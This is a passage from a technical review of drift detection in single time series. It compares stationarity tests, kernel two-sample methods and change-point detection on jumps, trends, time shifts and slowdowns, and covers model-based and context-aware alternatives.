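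Gardner proposes dropping the imagined population of series and defining the probability of an event as the fraction of time it holds in the recorded series, which he acknowledges is unorthodox. This removes the mismatch between series and process, but it does not distinguish drift from an expected cycle. In the flip example, the fraction of time spent at −1 is 0 on one side of the flip and 1 on the other. Similarly, the fraction of time a sine wave spends above zero alternates between 1 and 0 from one half-cycle to the next.

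### KCP, ADF and KPSS on the flip and the sine wave

Hinder and colleagues generated series from the flip and sine examples, using a stationary and a non-stationary version of each. In both versions, KCP located every flip to within two samples and marked every point on the sine waves as a change. When the researchers instead took one value from each of many series, KCP raised an alarm only if the process was non-stationary, as the theorem predicts. The ADF and KPSS p-values did not differ between the stationary and non-stationary versions. The researchers concluded that the tests respond to properties of the single series and do not check whether the underlying process is stationary.

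The KCP results support the researchers' argument but also show a weakness of KCP. A sine wave contains no unexpected change, so by their standard every change point KCP detected in it is a false alarm.

The ADF and KPSS result for the flip example was certain in advance. Changing p affects only how often the series jumps up and how often it jumps down, and reversing the sign of every value changes neither test statistic. The ADF regression gives the same φ̂ and standard error, and KPSS squares the partial sums, so their sign has no effect. The p-values therefore have exactly the same distribution for every p. Adding π to the phase of the sine wave also reverses its sign, so the p-values have the same distribution with ε = π as with ε = 0.

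No other test on a single series could do much better. Suppose a test rejects stationarity for at most 5% of series from the fair-coin flip process. Half of those series start at −1 and half at 1. Even if the non-stationary version produces only the half that the test rejects more often, the rejection rate at most doubles, to 10%. The same limit applies to the sine wave for any ε up to π, because removing at most half of the phases at most doubles the probability of those that remain. Longer recordings or more frequent samples do not raise this limit.

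It is therefore unfair to blame ADF and KPSS for failing to distinguish the two versions. A better criticism concerns what they report about the stationary version alone. With 480 equally spaced values and 17 lags, the level version of KPSS would reject stationarity for roughly nine in ten series from the fair-coin process, although that process is stationary. The ADF statistic with a constant and no lagged differences is about

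−√((1 − C)/C)

where C is the flip time as a fraction of the record. It passes the critical value of −2.86 only if the flip comes in the first 11% of the series. ADF would therefore fail to reject a unit root in about 89% of cases, although the process has no unit root.

Both results would usually count as alarms, but they are wrong as conclusions about the process. KPSS critical values are valid only if dependence fades quickly relative to the length of the record, which it does not do in the flip process. *Stationarity as a Path Property with Applications in Time Series Analysis* (Shen and Wirjanto, 2015) notes more generally that the concept of a unit root comes from linear autoregressive models with finite-variance errors, so tests based on it are not always suitable for checking stationarity in general.

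### The examples under stricter definitions

Hinder and colleagues call their single-time definition "strict" stationarity in their conclusion, but it is a weak condition, so the examples might depend on it. The table shows whether the examples and two variants of them meet each of the three definitions.

| Process | What each series does | Single-time | Wide-sense | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
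| Flip at a random time, fair starting sign | Jumps once | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flip always halfway, fair starting sign | Jumps once | Yes | No | No |
| New labelling rule every N steps | Drifts repeatedly | Yes | Yes | No |
| New labelling rule with probability 1/N at each step | Drifts repeatedly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sine wave, uniform phase | Repeats a cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The random flip satisfies the strict definition of stationarity. For any set of times, the probability that the flip falls between two neighbouring times equals the gap between them. If the flip falls outside the whole set, all the values share one sign, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Shifting all the times together within the interval changes neither fact. If the flip always came halfway, the distribution at each single time would still be constant, but two values would differ exactly when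 their times were on opposite sides of the midpoint, so shifting both times together could change their joint distribution.

The labelling example fails the strict definition because its changes, too, come at fixed times. If two inputs form an angle θ, their labels agree with probability 1 − θ/π under a shared rule, but with probability one half if the rule is redrawn between them. The joint distribution of two neighbouring records therefore depends on where they fall in the N-step block. Such a process is *cyclostationary* with period N, which *Group Symmetry and Covariance Regularization* (2011) defines as having joint distributions that do not change under displacements of N steps.

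Drawing a new rule with probability 1/N at each step makes the example strictly stationary, because a change is then equally likely at every position in the stream. Dependence still fades, since records h steps apart share a rule with probability (1 − 1/N)^h, and a classifier still fails after each redraw. The argument therefore also holds under strict stationarity, although one of the published examples is stationary only under the weak definition.

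Hinder and colleagues suggest that wide-sense stationarity might suit some cases. It does not help with these examples, because the stationary versions of all three satisfy it. In the labelling example, the labels at different steps are uncorrelated even under a shared rule, so means and covariances do not reveal the redraws.

The flip example works only if the record is finite. On an infinite timeline, no strictly stationary process can produce series that flip exactly once, because the flip would have to be equally likely in every hour, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1.

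### Stationarity of a single path

Stationarity is hard to apply directly to one series. Hinder and colleagues consider requiring the series to have the same value at two randomly chosen times, with probability 1. They prove that only series that are constant at almost all times meet this condition, so every cycle and all noise would count as drift.

Shen and Wirjanto give a less restrictive definition for infinitely long series. Their main condition is that any pattern that occurs once must recur with a positive long-run frequency. Two further conditions prevent a lasting share of the values from escaping to infinity and require the long-run frequencies to describe an ergodic process. A sine wave sampled at regular intervals meets these conditions. A series that changes permanently from −1 to 1 fails because the change never recurs. Both classifications are what an operator would want.

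This definition works less well with noise. If the flipping series also contains independent normal noise, every pattern from before the flip will eventually recur after it, however rarely. The finite stretch before the flip does not affect long-run frequencies, so the series meets the definition despite the jump. A definition based on infinite series is therefore of little use for finding one change in a year of noisy data.

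### Which random quantities to hold fixed

Hydrologists have had a similar dispute about the word "stationarity". Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, agree that change in a series does not imply a non-stationary process. They describe a synthetic series, generated by a stationary process, whose first 150 values include a large rise at step 70 and a smaller drop at step 120. Common practice would treat these changes as non-stationarities and fit three separate regimes.

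Under one definition, a process is non-stationary only if its change follows a deterministic function of time, established by reasoning and checked against new data. This is nearly the reverse of what an operator needs, because a predictable daily cycle could count as non-stationary while an unexplained jump would not.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari also discuss a process x_t = a·u_t, where the factor a is drawn at random once and stays the same for the whole series. One series can show only how the process behaves for that value of a. They argue that this conditional process is usually the one of interest, because a physical system has only one history.

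The same idea resolves two of the three examples. If we hold the flip time and the signs fixed, the distribution changes at C, so non-stationarity and drift coincide again. If we hold the sequence of labelling rules fixed, the second example becomes an ordinary stream of independent records with drift. The sine wave example remains unresolved, because if we hold the phase fixed, the wave's value changes all the time and the whole cycle would count as drift. Non-stationarity can still define drift if the operator first decides which random quantities to hold fixed and which regular changes to expect.

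### Definitions since 2023

Researchers still often use the older definitions. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) defines drift for independent observations. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) defines it as a change in distribution from one time step to the next, but notes that some researchers prefer to model drift as a process of distributions.

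A separate objection applies even to independent data. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that drift detection is ill-posed because a detector's result depends on how it divides the data, and because operators can rarely verify an alarm. In their example, the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 rises in steps from 0 to 10. Splitting the data in the middle gives two windows whose means differ by only about 5, and moving the split does not bring the difference closer to 10. They also warn that better accuracy after retraining does not prove that a detector found real drift, since frequent retraining can improve accuracy by itself.

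The objection is stronger for the size and date of a change than for whether a change occurred. If the observations are independent and two windows have different distributions, the distribution must have changed at some point, wherever the boundary lies. This inference fails for a single dependent series. Two adjacent half-cycles of a sine wave contain quite different values, even when the process is stationary and the series continues exactly as expected.

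## Jumps, trends, time shifts and slowdowns compared

In the second experiment of their December 2023 paper, Hinder and colleagues measured how well the classical tools find unexpected changes in a single series. They generated artificial series, decided in advance which changes counted as drift, and scored each tool on how well it separated the drifting series from the others.

### Signals, changes and scores

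Each series consisted of a signal and normally distributed noise. The researchers used three signals:

- **Jump:** a constant level that moves once, modelled on the sign-flip process.
- **Lemniscate:** f(t) = C₁ cos(t) + C₂ sin(2t)/2, a smooth wave made of two frequencies. (Plotting one term against the other traces a figure of eight, hence the name.)
- **Square wave:** a signal that switches back and forth between two levels.

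The change always came in the middle of the series. In the jump series, the mean changed. The other two signals underwent either a time shift, from f(t) to f(t + d), or a slowdown, from f(t) to f(ct). The researchers varied the size of each change. They also ran every setting with an added linear trend, which did not count as drift.

MMD and the kernel Fisher discriminant ratio (KFDR) were given the true time of the possible change, so they only had to compare the data before and after it. KCP had to find the change itself, and its score was the number of change points it reported. The score for every other tool was its p-value. ADF and KPSS corrected for a linear trend.

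The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times, in ten batches of 100, and computed the ROC-AUC. Because this measure does not depend on a threshold, it can make the tools look better than they would perform in use. Suppose a score is normally distributed with the same spread in series with and without drift, but averages one standard deviation higher in the drifting series. The AUC is then 0.76, but a threshold that gives 5% false alarms detects only 26% of the drifting series. With a gap of two standard deviations, the AUC is 0.92 and a threshold with the same false alarm rate detects 64%.

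### Results

The paper plots the AUC against the size of the change and summarises the curves in words:

| Change | MMD and KFDR, given the true change time | KCP | ADF and KPSS, corrected for trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, no trend | Worked | Worked | Worked quite well |
| Jump, with a trend | Failed | Failed | Less affected by the trend |
| Time shift | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Moderate slowdown | Failed | Failed | Worked quite well |
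| Extreme slowdown | Worked | Worked | Worked quite well |

Every established tool failed to detect the time shift on both signals. Only the researchers' own method, which fits the expected pattern and checks the residuals, worked. The researchers were somewhat surprised that KCP and KFDR failed, since both were designed for time series.

### A time shift leaves the same values in each half

The hourly payment volume from earlier is sin(2πt/24) plus independent noise of standard deviation 0.5, over 480 hours. A six-hour time shift at the midpoint moves the daily peak from six in the evening to noon. Each half contains ten whole days, so the wave takes each of its values equally often in both halves. The expected average of any function of a single value is therefore the same before and after the shift, so the two mean embeddings are equal and the population MMD is zero.

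This holds for any repeating signal and any time shift, so changing the kernel or bandwidth or adding more days of data would not help. KFDR also fails because it rescales the same difference between mean embeddings. Giving both methods the true change time did not help either, because there was no difference to detect at that time.

If a half does not contain a whole number of cycles, the leftover part can differ between the halves, but its effect shrinks as the number of cycles grows. In this example, the leftover part moves the mean of a half by at most 0.03, about as much as the noise does.

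Shuffling raises the standard deviation of the difference between the two means from 0.046 to 0.079. In the original order, the cycles average out within each half, but shuffling distributes high and low hours between the halves at random. A comparison of means whose 5% threshold comes from shuffling would therefore raise an alarm on fewer than one unchanged series in a thousand. A cycle that fits the windows exactly makes the test too cautious, the opposite of what happened in the AR(1) example.

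The existing theory for KCP does not cover this case. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia assume that neighbouring segments have different mean embeddings, and a time shift over whole cycles violates that assumption. KCP may still report many change points by splitting the cycles themselves, with or without the shift. The number of change points can hardly distinguish the two waves, because the unchanged wave has 40 stretches on one side of zero, each 12 hours long, and the shifted wave has 41, two of them only six hours long.

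ADF and KPSS take order into account, but the time-shifted wave follows the same recurrence before and after the shift, as derived earlier. The researchers also tried autoregressive models, which predict each value from the preceding ones, but these worked only on the jump series. On the time-shifted wave, such a model makes a few bad predictions around the splice, where the old and new signals meet. After that, the wave follows the rule the model has already learned.

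### How slow is slow enough for a kernel test

A slowdown also leaves the values unchanged if the second half contains a whole number of cycles. The table gives the population MMD² between the two halves of the payment series, derived for a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. For comparison, the biased estimate averages about 0.003 for two independent samples of 240 values from the same distribution.

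| Speed c after the midpoint | Cycles in the second half | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.006 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0 (frozen) | 0 | 0.046 |

MMD depends on the part of a cycle left over at the end of each half and on how much of the half it fills, so MMD does not rise steadily as the signal slows. With 2.5 cycles in each half, the extra half-cycle gives the second half slightly more low values than high ones. With half a cycle, the second half contains only low values, and MMD detects the change easily. At one tenth of the original speed, each half contains exactly one cycle and MMD is back to zero, although by the earlier derivation KPSS without lags would clearly reject stationarity at that speed.

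How easily a frozen signal can be detected depends on where it stops. Under the formula f(ct), a signal with c = 0 stays at f(0). The sine wave freezes at 0, its average, so only the spread changes. A square wave between −1 and 1 that freezes at 1 gives an MMD² of about 0.30, more than six times the value for the sine wave. The lemniscate freezes at C₁, although its average over a cycle is 0. So for both signals in the experiment, the most extreme slowdown was close to a jump in the mean, which would explain why the kernel methods could detect it.

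Whether KCP detects a slowdown depends on the penalty b. With a linear kernel, giving each half-cycle its own segment reduces the fitting error by about 4.8/c per segment in the slowed part of the payment series. If b is above 4.8, KCP does not split the original cycles, and it starts to split the slower ones only when c falls below about 4.8/b, which is one fifth of the original speed for b = 24. This is consistent with the experiment, where KCP detected only extreme slowdowns.

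With a penalty of 4, the ranking would reverse. KCP would place a change point every half-cycle, and the second half of the slowed series has only 10 half-cycles, compared with 20 in the unchanged series. The slowed series would therefore get fewer change points and look less like drift.

ADF and KPSS do well at ranking slowed series against unchanged ones, but an operator needs alarms. By the earlier derivation, neither test would normally signal a slowdown to half speed at the usual 0.05 level. To make use of a high AUC, the operator would need comparable unchanged series to set a better threshold and, with only one logged metric, may not have them.

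### Why a trend spoils the kernel methods

If the payment series rises by 0.002 per hour throughout, the means of its two halves differ by 0.48, almost six times the standard deviation of that difference after shuffling. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles would nearly always return its smallest possible p-value, 1/1,001.

If half of the series also jump up by 0.5 at the midpoint, the means of their first and second halves differ by 0.98, but they get the same p-value of 1/1,001 as the other series. Since the scores are tied, the AUC is 0.5. The test is right to reject the null hypothesis every time, because the two halves of each series have different distributions, but its p-value can't distinguish the series that jumped from those that didn't. This is partly due to the choice of score, since the MMD value itself would still be larger for the series that jumped up.

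No choice of score would make MMD detect a jump in the other direction. If the series drops by 0.48 at the midpoint, the second half climbs through the same range as the first. The MMD between the halves is then zero, so the test ranks this sawtooth below an unbroken line, although only the sawtooth contains drift by the researchers' definition.

KCP divides a ramp into segments even if the ramp contains no jump, as the earlier calculation showed. Adding a modest jump mostly moves one of the segment boundaries and barely changes how many there are.

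With the standard trend correction, adding a straight line to a series does not change the ADF or KPSS statistic. The line changes only the fitted constant and slope, so the KPSS residuals stay the same, as do φ̂ and its standard error in the ADF regression. The paper describes these tests as "less affected" by the trend, which is weaker than this result. If the researchers used the standard trend terms, any remaining differences would be due to chance.

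The correction also makes the KPSS test less sensitive to jumps, because a line fits a jump fairly well. For a jump in the middle of the series, the fitted line absorbs 75% of the variance that the jump creates. The jump's contribution to the KPSS statistic falls from about nδ²/(48s²) in the level version to nδ²/(1920s²) in the trend version, a factor of 40.

Suppose a series has 480 independent values with standard deviation 1 and a jump of 0.5, and the KPSS test uses no lags. The jump raises the average level statistic from 0.17 to about 2.5, far above its critical value of 0.463. The average trend statistic rises only from 0.07 to about 0.13, below its critical value of 0.146. That increase may be enough to rank most drifting series above unchanged ones, but an operator using the trend statistic at the 0.05 level would miss many of these jumps.

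### When the trend is the fault

How we judge the tests on trends depends on the researchers' decision not to count a trend as drift. The same tests could be judged differently if a rising series were labelled as drift and a flat one were not.

| Tool | Trend expected, jump counts as drift | Trend itself counts as drift |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and KFDR on the two halves | Alarm on every series with a clear trend, so no separation | Good separation |
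| KCP | Reports boundaries on the ramp with or without a jump | Good separation, but the dates mean nothing |
| ADF and KPSS with trend correction | Scores unaffected by the trend | AUC of exactly 0.5 |

The last entry follows from the invariance. Because adding a straight line to a series does not change the statistic, flat and rising series have the same distribution of p-values, however steep the rise. The kernel methods "failed" on trends because they reacted to them, while ADF and KPSS "succeeded" because they could not react to them.

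Many real cases lie between these two conventions. If refused payments stay level for months and then begin to climb, the trend correction removes only part of the change. For a rise that starts at the midpoint, a single fitted line absorbs 80% of the variance the rise creates, leaving 20% for ADF and KPSS to test. Omitting the trend term makes KPSS much more sensitive to such a rise, but it also makes KPSS reject for a trend that the operator has known about for years.

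### Giving the test more than single values

MMD misses slowdowns because it compares single values without their order. In *Detecting Change-Points in Time Series by Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Sinn, Ghodsi and Keller (2012) applied it instead to *ordinal patterns*, which record only the ranking of a few neighbouring values. Four values can appear in 24 orders. The researchers cut a series into blocks of about 500 values, counted how often each order occurred in each block, and treated the 24 frequencies of a block as one data point. They then looked for the split that gave the largest MMD between the blocks before it and the blocks after it.

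This method located a change from about 90 to 105 beats per minute in a heart recording. In simulations, it also found changes in the correlation between neighbouring values. The method needed a correction for small changes, because without it the method tended to put the split next to one end of the series.

The sine wave shows why this works. Without noise, four consecutive hourly values rise or fall steadily in 83% of cases and contain a turning point in the rest. At half speed, turning points are half as common per hour, so the share that rises or falls steadily increases to 92%. Noise would make this difference much harder to see.

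A method based on ordinal patterns cannot detect a jump, because adding a constant to every value after the midpoint alters only the three patterns that span the boundary. It would also miss a database's switch from euros to cents. Sinn and colleagues wanted this insensitivity to scale because a slightly displaced electrode changes the scale of a brain recording even when the patient has not changed.

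A time shift, too, alters only the three patterns at the splice. It multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a complex number of size 1, so comparing the strength of each frequency before and after the midpoint would not reveal it. That comparison suits slowdowns, although *Change Point Detection in the Frequency Domain with Statistical Reliability* (2025) notes that only a few studies look for change points in frequency.

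To detect a time shift, a test needs the time of day of each value. One way to include it is to treat each day of the payment series as a single data point with 24 coordinates, one per hour. Two days from the same half of the series then have an average squared distance of 12, all from noise, while two days on opposite sides of a six-hour shift have an average of 36. With ten days on each side, the twenty days can be split into two equal groups in 184,756 ways, so a permutation test can produce a small p-value. Smaller shifts are harder to detect because a one-hour shift adds only 0.8 to the average squared distance.

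Factories often collect data in this form already. Wolf and Windisch (2024), in *A method to benchmark high-dimensional process drift detection*, study curves such as the force a press exerts during each stroke. In their artificial data, wear can gradually move the point of maximum force along the curve. Each curve begins at the start of a stroke, so a later peak produces a different vector. They warn against confusing this problem with drift in a time series, where nothing marks the start of a cycle. The operator of a payment system can use the clock to mark cycles, but must know that the relevant cycle is a day and not a week.

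### A later comparison on seasonal series

The 2023 experiment seems to have no published replication. The nearest later comparison, *Online Changepoint Detection via Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2024), tests similar changes on sine waves but includes none of the five established tools from that experiment. Each series had 600 values and a change at 300, and a method had to raise its alarm within the next 30 steps. The table gives each method's F1 score at its best setting, then at its default setting.

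| Change at step 300 | EWMA | RuLSIF | CPDMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, by −0.5, 0.5 or 1 | 0.997 / 0 | 1.000 / 0.877 | 0.994 / 0.973 |
| Period, from 25 steps to 30, 21 or 19 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.917 / 0 | 0.912 / 0.855 |
| Slope of an existing trend | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.753 / 0.664 |

EWMA is a running average that gives recent values more weight. Like MMD, RuLSIF compares the distributions of two windows, but its data points are short stretches of consecutive values. CPDMD, the paper's own method, fits a linear model of the dynamics to recent data and monitors how well the model reproduces that data.

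These results agree with the 2023 experiment on trends. On series with a steady trend and no change, RuLSIF raised a false alarm after 44 steps on average, even at its best setting. Methods that compare neighbouring windows react to the trend itself, so they raise alarms long before the trend changes.

In the period results, RuLSIF detected mild changes of speed, including a slowdown to five sixths. This supports the idea that a two-sample method can detect slowdowns if it receives stretches of the series instead of single values. But RuLSIF needed careful tuning. The default setting detected nothing, and the best one raised a false alarm after about 400 steps on unchanged series.

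The paper's best F1 score on changes of slope, 0.827, is misleading. It belongs to EWMVar, a version of EWMA that tracks the variance. On series with no change, the same setting raised an alarm after about 208 steps, with a standard deviation of only seven. The longest possible run is 99,900 steps in a series of 100,000, which implies that the count starts after a 100-step warm-up. EWMVar therefore raises its alarm around step 308 whether or not the slope changes at step 300, and step 308 is inside the 30-step window for a correct detection.

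### Limits of the 2023 experiment

Every change came at the midpoint, which favours most of the tools. This gives MMD two equal windows, and a jump there increases the level version of the KPSS statistic most. But operators mainly want to catch recent changes, which leave only a short stretch of new data. Supplying the true change time also helped MMD and KFDR, since searching many possible times would require a stricter threshold.

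The slowdowns also displaced the signal suddenly, because at time t₀ it switches from f(t₀) to f(ct₀), which usually lies elsewhere in the cycle. A continuous slowdown would follow f(t₀ + c(t − t₀)). *Online Changepoint Detection via Dynamic Mode Decomposition* chose its periods to avoid such breaks, on the grounds that they make subtle changes trivial to detect. The break probably does not explain why ADF and KPSS detected the slowdowns, since neither test detected the time shifts, which had the same kind of break.

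The jump series had no cycle, so the experiment does not cover a jump in a seasonal metric such as payment volume. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) explains that this case is harder because a regular oscillation can look like a change in the mean, and a real change near a peak or trough can disappear in the oscillation. MMD would avoid much of this problem with windows of whole days, but KCP would not, because it sets its own boundaries.

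The noise was normally distributed in every setting, and the paper describes no serial dependence in it. Strong dependence would also hurt the tools that did well. The KPSS partial sums grow when noise carries over from hour to hour, much as they do when a cycle slows, so a slowdown could become hard to distinguish from ordinary noise.

Real series would settle some of these questions if anyone knew for certain when they drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues think the field relies too heavily on synthetic data because real data lack these labels. They used 11 real or partly real streams instead, so they could measure only the accuracy of the retrained models, not whether the alarms were right. Vaquet and colleagues' simulated water network is a compromise, with realistic daily and weekly cycles and a known starting time for each leak. But a leak changes the pressure itself, so their study does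 not show how the tools would handle a time shift, such as a town starting its day an hour later.

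## Modelling the expected pattern and testing what remains

Only one method in the 2023 experiment detected time shifts. It treats drift as Hinder and colleagues do, as a change that a model of the series' normal behaviour cannot account for without refitting. If the model includes daily cycles, a six-hour shift in the cycle counts as drift, but the ordinary cycle does not.

### Consistency

Given a class of models, such as all straight lines plus a daily wave, we can fit a series with the single model that has the smallest total loss, or cut the series into windows and fit a separate model from the class to each. The series is *consistent* with the class if no way of cutting it lowers the total loss.

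In symbols, let f(x, t) be the loss of one candidate model when the series has the value x at time t, for example (x − g(t))² for a model g. Let F be the set of these loss functions and P a weighting of the times. A recorded series x_t is consistent with F if the left side below is finite and

min over f of ∫ f(x_t, t) dP(t) = min over windows Wᵢ and fᵢ of Σ ∫_{Wᵢ} fᵢ(x_t, t) dP(t)

The formal definition uses infima because a minimum may not exist. The right side can never be larger than the left, because the same model can be used in every window.

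If a sensor reads −1 for the first half of the record and 1 for the second, the best single constant is 0, with an average squared loss of 1. Fitting a separate constant to each half reduces the loss to 0, so the series is inconsistent with the class of constants. A noise-free daily sine wave is consistent with the class of daily waves, whatever its phase. Both results depend only on the observed series, not on others the process might have produced. If a sine wave of amplitude 1 shifts by six hours at the midpoint, the best single daily wave is the average of the old and new waves, which leaves an average squared loss of 0.25. Fitting a separate wave to each half reduces that loss to 0.

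Hinder and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible classes of continuous functions, a series is consistent exactly when it belongs to the class or is a limit of functions in it. Testing for drift then means testing whether the model fits.

The definition is too strict to use directly on noisy data. If every observation gets its own window, a constant fits each one exactly, so splitting always lowers the loss. A practical test has to separate noise from structure the model has missed.

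### The k-local mean squared error

Let the series be X_t = f(t) + ε_t, with independent noise of mean zero. The test works as follows:

1. Fit a global model f̂, such as a trend plus a cycle, to the whole series.
2. Subtract f̂ from the series to get the residuals.
3. Average each run of k consecutive residuals, where k is odd.
4. Square these averages and take their mean.

The result is the *k-local MSE*:

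lMSE_k = (1/(n − k)) Σᵢ [ (1/k) Σⱼ (X_{i+j} − f̂(t_{i+j})) ]²

Here i runs along the series and j from −(k − 1)/2 to (k − 1)/2. Averaging k independent noise values divides their variance by k. Structure the model has missed survives the averaging if it changes little within k steps.

The table shows the test applied to the earlier example of 480 hours of payment volume with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The model is a straight line plus a daily wave. All figures are derived approximations.

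| k | Unchanged series | Random spread of that value | After a six-hour shift | After a jump of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.27 | 0.065 |
| 9 | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.18 | 0.043 |
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.024 |

Without smoothing, the jump raises the statistic by only about one standard deviation. Smoothing with k = 25 increases this to about five, but almost removes the signal from the time shift, because 25 hours cover a whole daily cycle and the missed wave averages out. The best k therefore depends on which change the operator wants to detect.

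Hinder and colleagues prove that the k-local MSE converges to the true squared error of the fitted model if k grows while k/n goes to zero. Increasing k averages out the noise, and letting k/n go to zero keeps the smoothing window short compared with the structure in the data. In the theorem, n grows because the same stretch of time is sampled more densely. Adding more days of hourly data does not make the sampling denser, since a daily cycle still spans only 24 values.

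Their error bound for finite n is wrong in some cases because it leaves out the structure that smoothing removes. Suppose a noise-free sine wave repeats every 25 samples, n is 1,000, and the model is a constant zero. The true error is 0.5 and the k-local MSE with k = 25 is zero, but the bound allows a difference of only about 0.10. The limiting result still holds for continuous signals.

It also matters whether the noise is independent. If neighbouring noise values have correlation 0.9, as in the earlier AR(1) example, averaging five of them reduces the variance only to 85% of its original value, compared with 20% for independent noise. The statistic then rises even when there is no drift.

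In the experiment, the global model was linear, with polynomial and trigonometric terms up to degree 15. The researchers fitted it with the ordinary squared error, which usually gave better results, and used the k-local version only for testing. The method performed quite well on every data set, but it was the only one with a model of the cycle, so the comparison reflects that knowledge as much as the statistic.

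An operator also needs a threshold for raising alarms. If the noise is independent, shuffling the residuals provides one. In the example with k = 5, shuffling after the six-hour shift would give values around 0.10, well below the actual 0.27.

### Simpler repairs on one sine wave

An existing test may be enough if the operator gives it better data. The results in this subsection are derived for the same payment series, with a change after 240 hours.

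If the operator fits the daily wave to only the first ten days, the residuals have variance 0.25 before a six-hour shift and 1.25 after it, and an ordinary MMD test can detect the difference. Fitting the wave to all 20 days would hide the shift from the test. The part of the wave that the fit misses would be the same size in both halves and differ only in sign, so the residuals would have the same distribution in each half.

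**One-step autoregressive residuals.** A model that predicts each value from the previous two has a typical error of 0.64 on this series. The expected error reaches 1.26 at the splice, where the shifted wave begins, but about two dozen of the 480 ordinary errors would be at least that large. After two steps, the predictions are as good as before. Slowing the signal to half speed reduces the typical error to 0.61, because a slower signal is easier to predict.

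However, if an otherwise level series jumps and its noise is independent, a model fitted before the jump keeps predicting the old level, so its error persists. This fits the experiment by Hinder and colleagues, in which such models worked only on the jump series.

Pairs of consecutive values (X_t, X_{t+1}) contain some information about speed. Without the noise, their correlation is 0.966 at full speed and 0.991 at half speed, so an MMD test on pairs can detect a slowdown. With the noise, the correlations are 0.64 and 0.66, which are hard to tell apart. Pairs of values six hours apart work better, because their correlation rises from 0 at full speed to 0.47 at half speed. No choice of gap reveals a time shift, because a shift changes only the few pairs that span the splice.

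An operator can take the time of day into account by computing MMD² separately for each hour and averaging the 24 results. This detects the six-hour shift because the expected volume at a given hour changes. At noon, for example, it rises from 0 to 1. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the population value is 0.43, compared with zero when the test ignores the hour. With ten days on each side, the biased estimate would average about 0.04 if nothing had changed. The hourly test also detects a slowdown. If the cycle runs at half speed, the expected volume at six in the evening alternates between 0.71 and −0.71 from day to day instead of staying at 1.

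To set the threshold, the operator should shuffle values only among observations from the same hour. This keeps the daily cycle intact, but it still requires the noise to be independent from day to day.

### Context-aware drift detection

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) generalises the comparison by hour to any *context*, a variable that the operator allows to change. In the paper's example, a wildlife camera's recent images were all taken at night. An ordinary two-sample test would report drift because the reference images include daytime ones. A context-aware test compares the new images with earlier images taken under similar conditions.

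The method estimates a conditional MMD:

1. Set aside some of the recent contexts, for example a quarter of them.
2. For each one, use kernel regression to estimate the mean embedding of the data in each window under that context. Observations with similar contexts get the most weight.
3. Compute the squared distance between the two embeddings and average it over the contexts set aside.
4. Compare the result with values obtained by randomly reassigning observations to the reference and current windows.

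The reassignment in step 4 has to depend on the context. If all recent images were taken at night, moving daytime images into the current window would produce a comparison that could never have occurred. The method therefore estimates the probability that an observation with a given context belongs to the current window and reassigns it with that probability.

In one experiment, each value was normally distributed around its context, and the recent contexts covered a narrower range than the reference contexts. Even a slight narrowing made the false-alarm rates of conventional tests badly wrong, while the context-aware test's rate stayed accurate. A simpler approach is to select reference data with matching contexts and run an ordinary MMD test. This also kept the false-alarm rate close to the right level, but it was less powerful because it still compared values from different contexts.

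On ImageNet photographs, the researchers used a classifier's predictions for six groups of objects as the context. The simpler approach no longer controlled its false alarms, but the context-aware test did. It was more powerful than ordinary MMD when the images in one or two groups changed, and about equally powerful when three or more did.

Every context in the current window must also be possible in the reference data. The hour of the day meets this requirement. No date in the current window occurs in the reference data, so the method cannot remove a trend by treating calendar time as context. The method also assumes that observations are independent given their contexts, so serially dependent noise can still cause false alarms.

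If labels are available, the operator can test for changes in P(Y | X) directly by using a payment's features as context and testing whether the labels have changed. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) proposes a monitor with separate statistics for changes in the inputs and changes in the relationship between inputs and labels. The population value of the second statistic is exactly zero when only the inputs change. Detectors that track prediction errors lack this property and can raise an alarm even when the relationship hasn't changed.

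*Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) also uses a conditional MMD, computed at individual values of the context. One experiment monitors a linear system whose dynamics switch partway through. With the current state as context and the next state as outcome, such a test is suited to detecting slowdowns, but it would still miss a time shift in a sine wave, as autoregressive models do.

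### The class of models decides what counts as drift

Consistency depends on which models the operator allows. In the payment example, the record contains 20 daily cycles. If the operator adds waves with 19 and 21 cycles per record to the model, they can combine with the daily wave to imitate a cycle that changes phase partway through. By derivation, the added waves absorb about 81% of the structure that a six-hour shift leaves behind. A model class with enough frequencies would absorb nearly all of it, and the shift would no longer count as drift.

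A model class that is too simple causes the opposite problem. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) studies *model drift*, a related property for independent data. In its strong form, model drift means that no single model in the class performs well in both time windows being compared. Such drift implies that the distribution has changed, but the relationship between inputs and labels may not have.

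Suppose Y is always X², and the inputs move from the interval [0, 1] to [1, 2]. The slope of the best-fitting straight line changes from 1 to 3, so a linear model needs retraining but a quadratic one does not.

Vaquet and colleagues recommend testing the data directly when the goal is monitoring, because a model's loss is only loosely connected to drift. A model that is too simple can miss a real change, and a harmless change in class proportions can alter the loss. In their leak experiments, forecasting models detected small leaks little better than chance, which supports this advice.

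Hinder and colleagues acknowledge that consistency closely resembles model drift, which they had already found unsuitable for monitoring independent data. They don't expect that result to hold for dependent data, since its proof relies heavily on independence, but they leave the question open. The time-shift experiment gives some reason for optimism, although its artificial signals suited the model class unusually well.

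### Baselines that keep refitting

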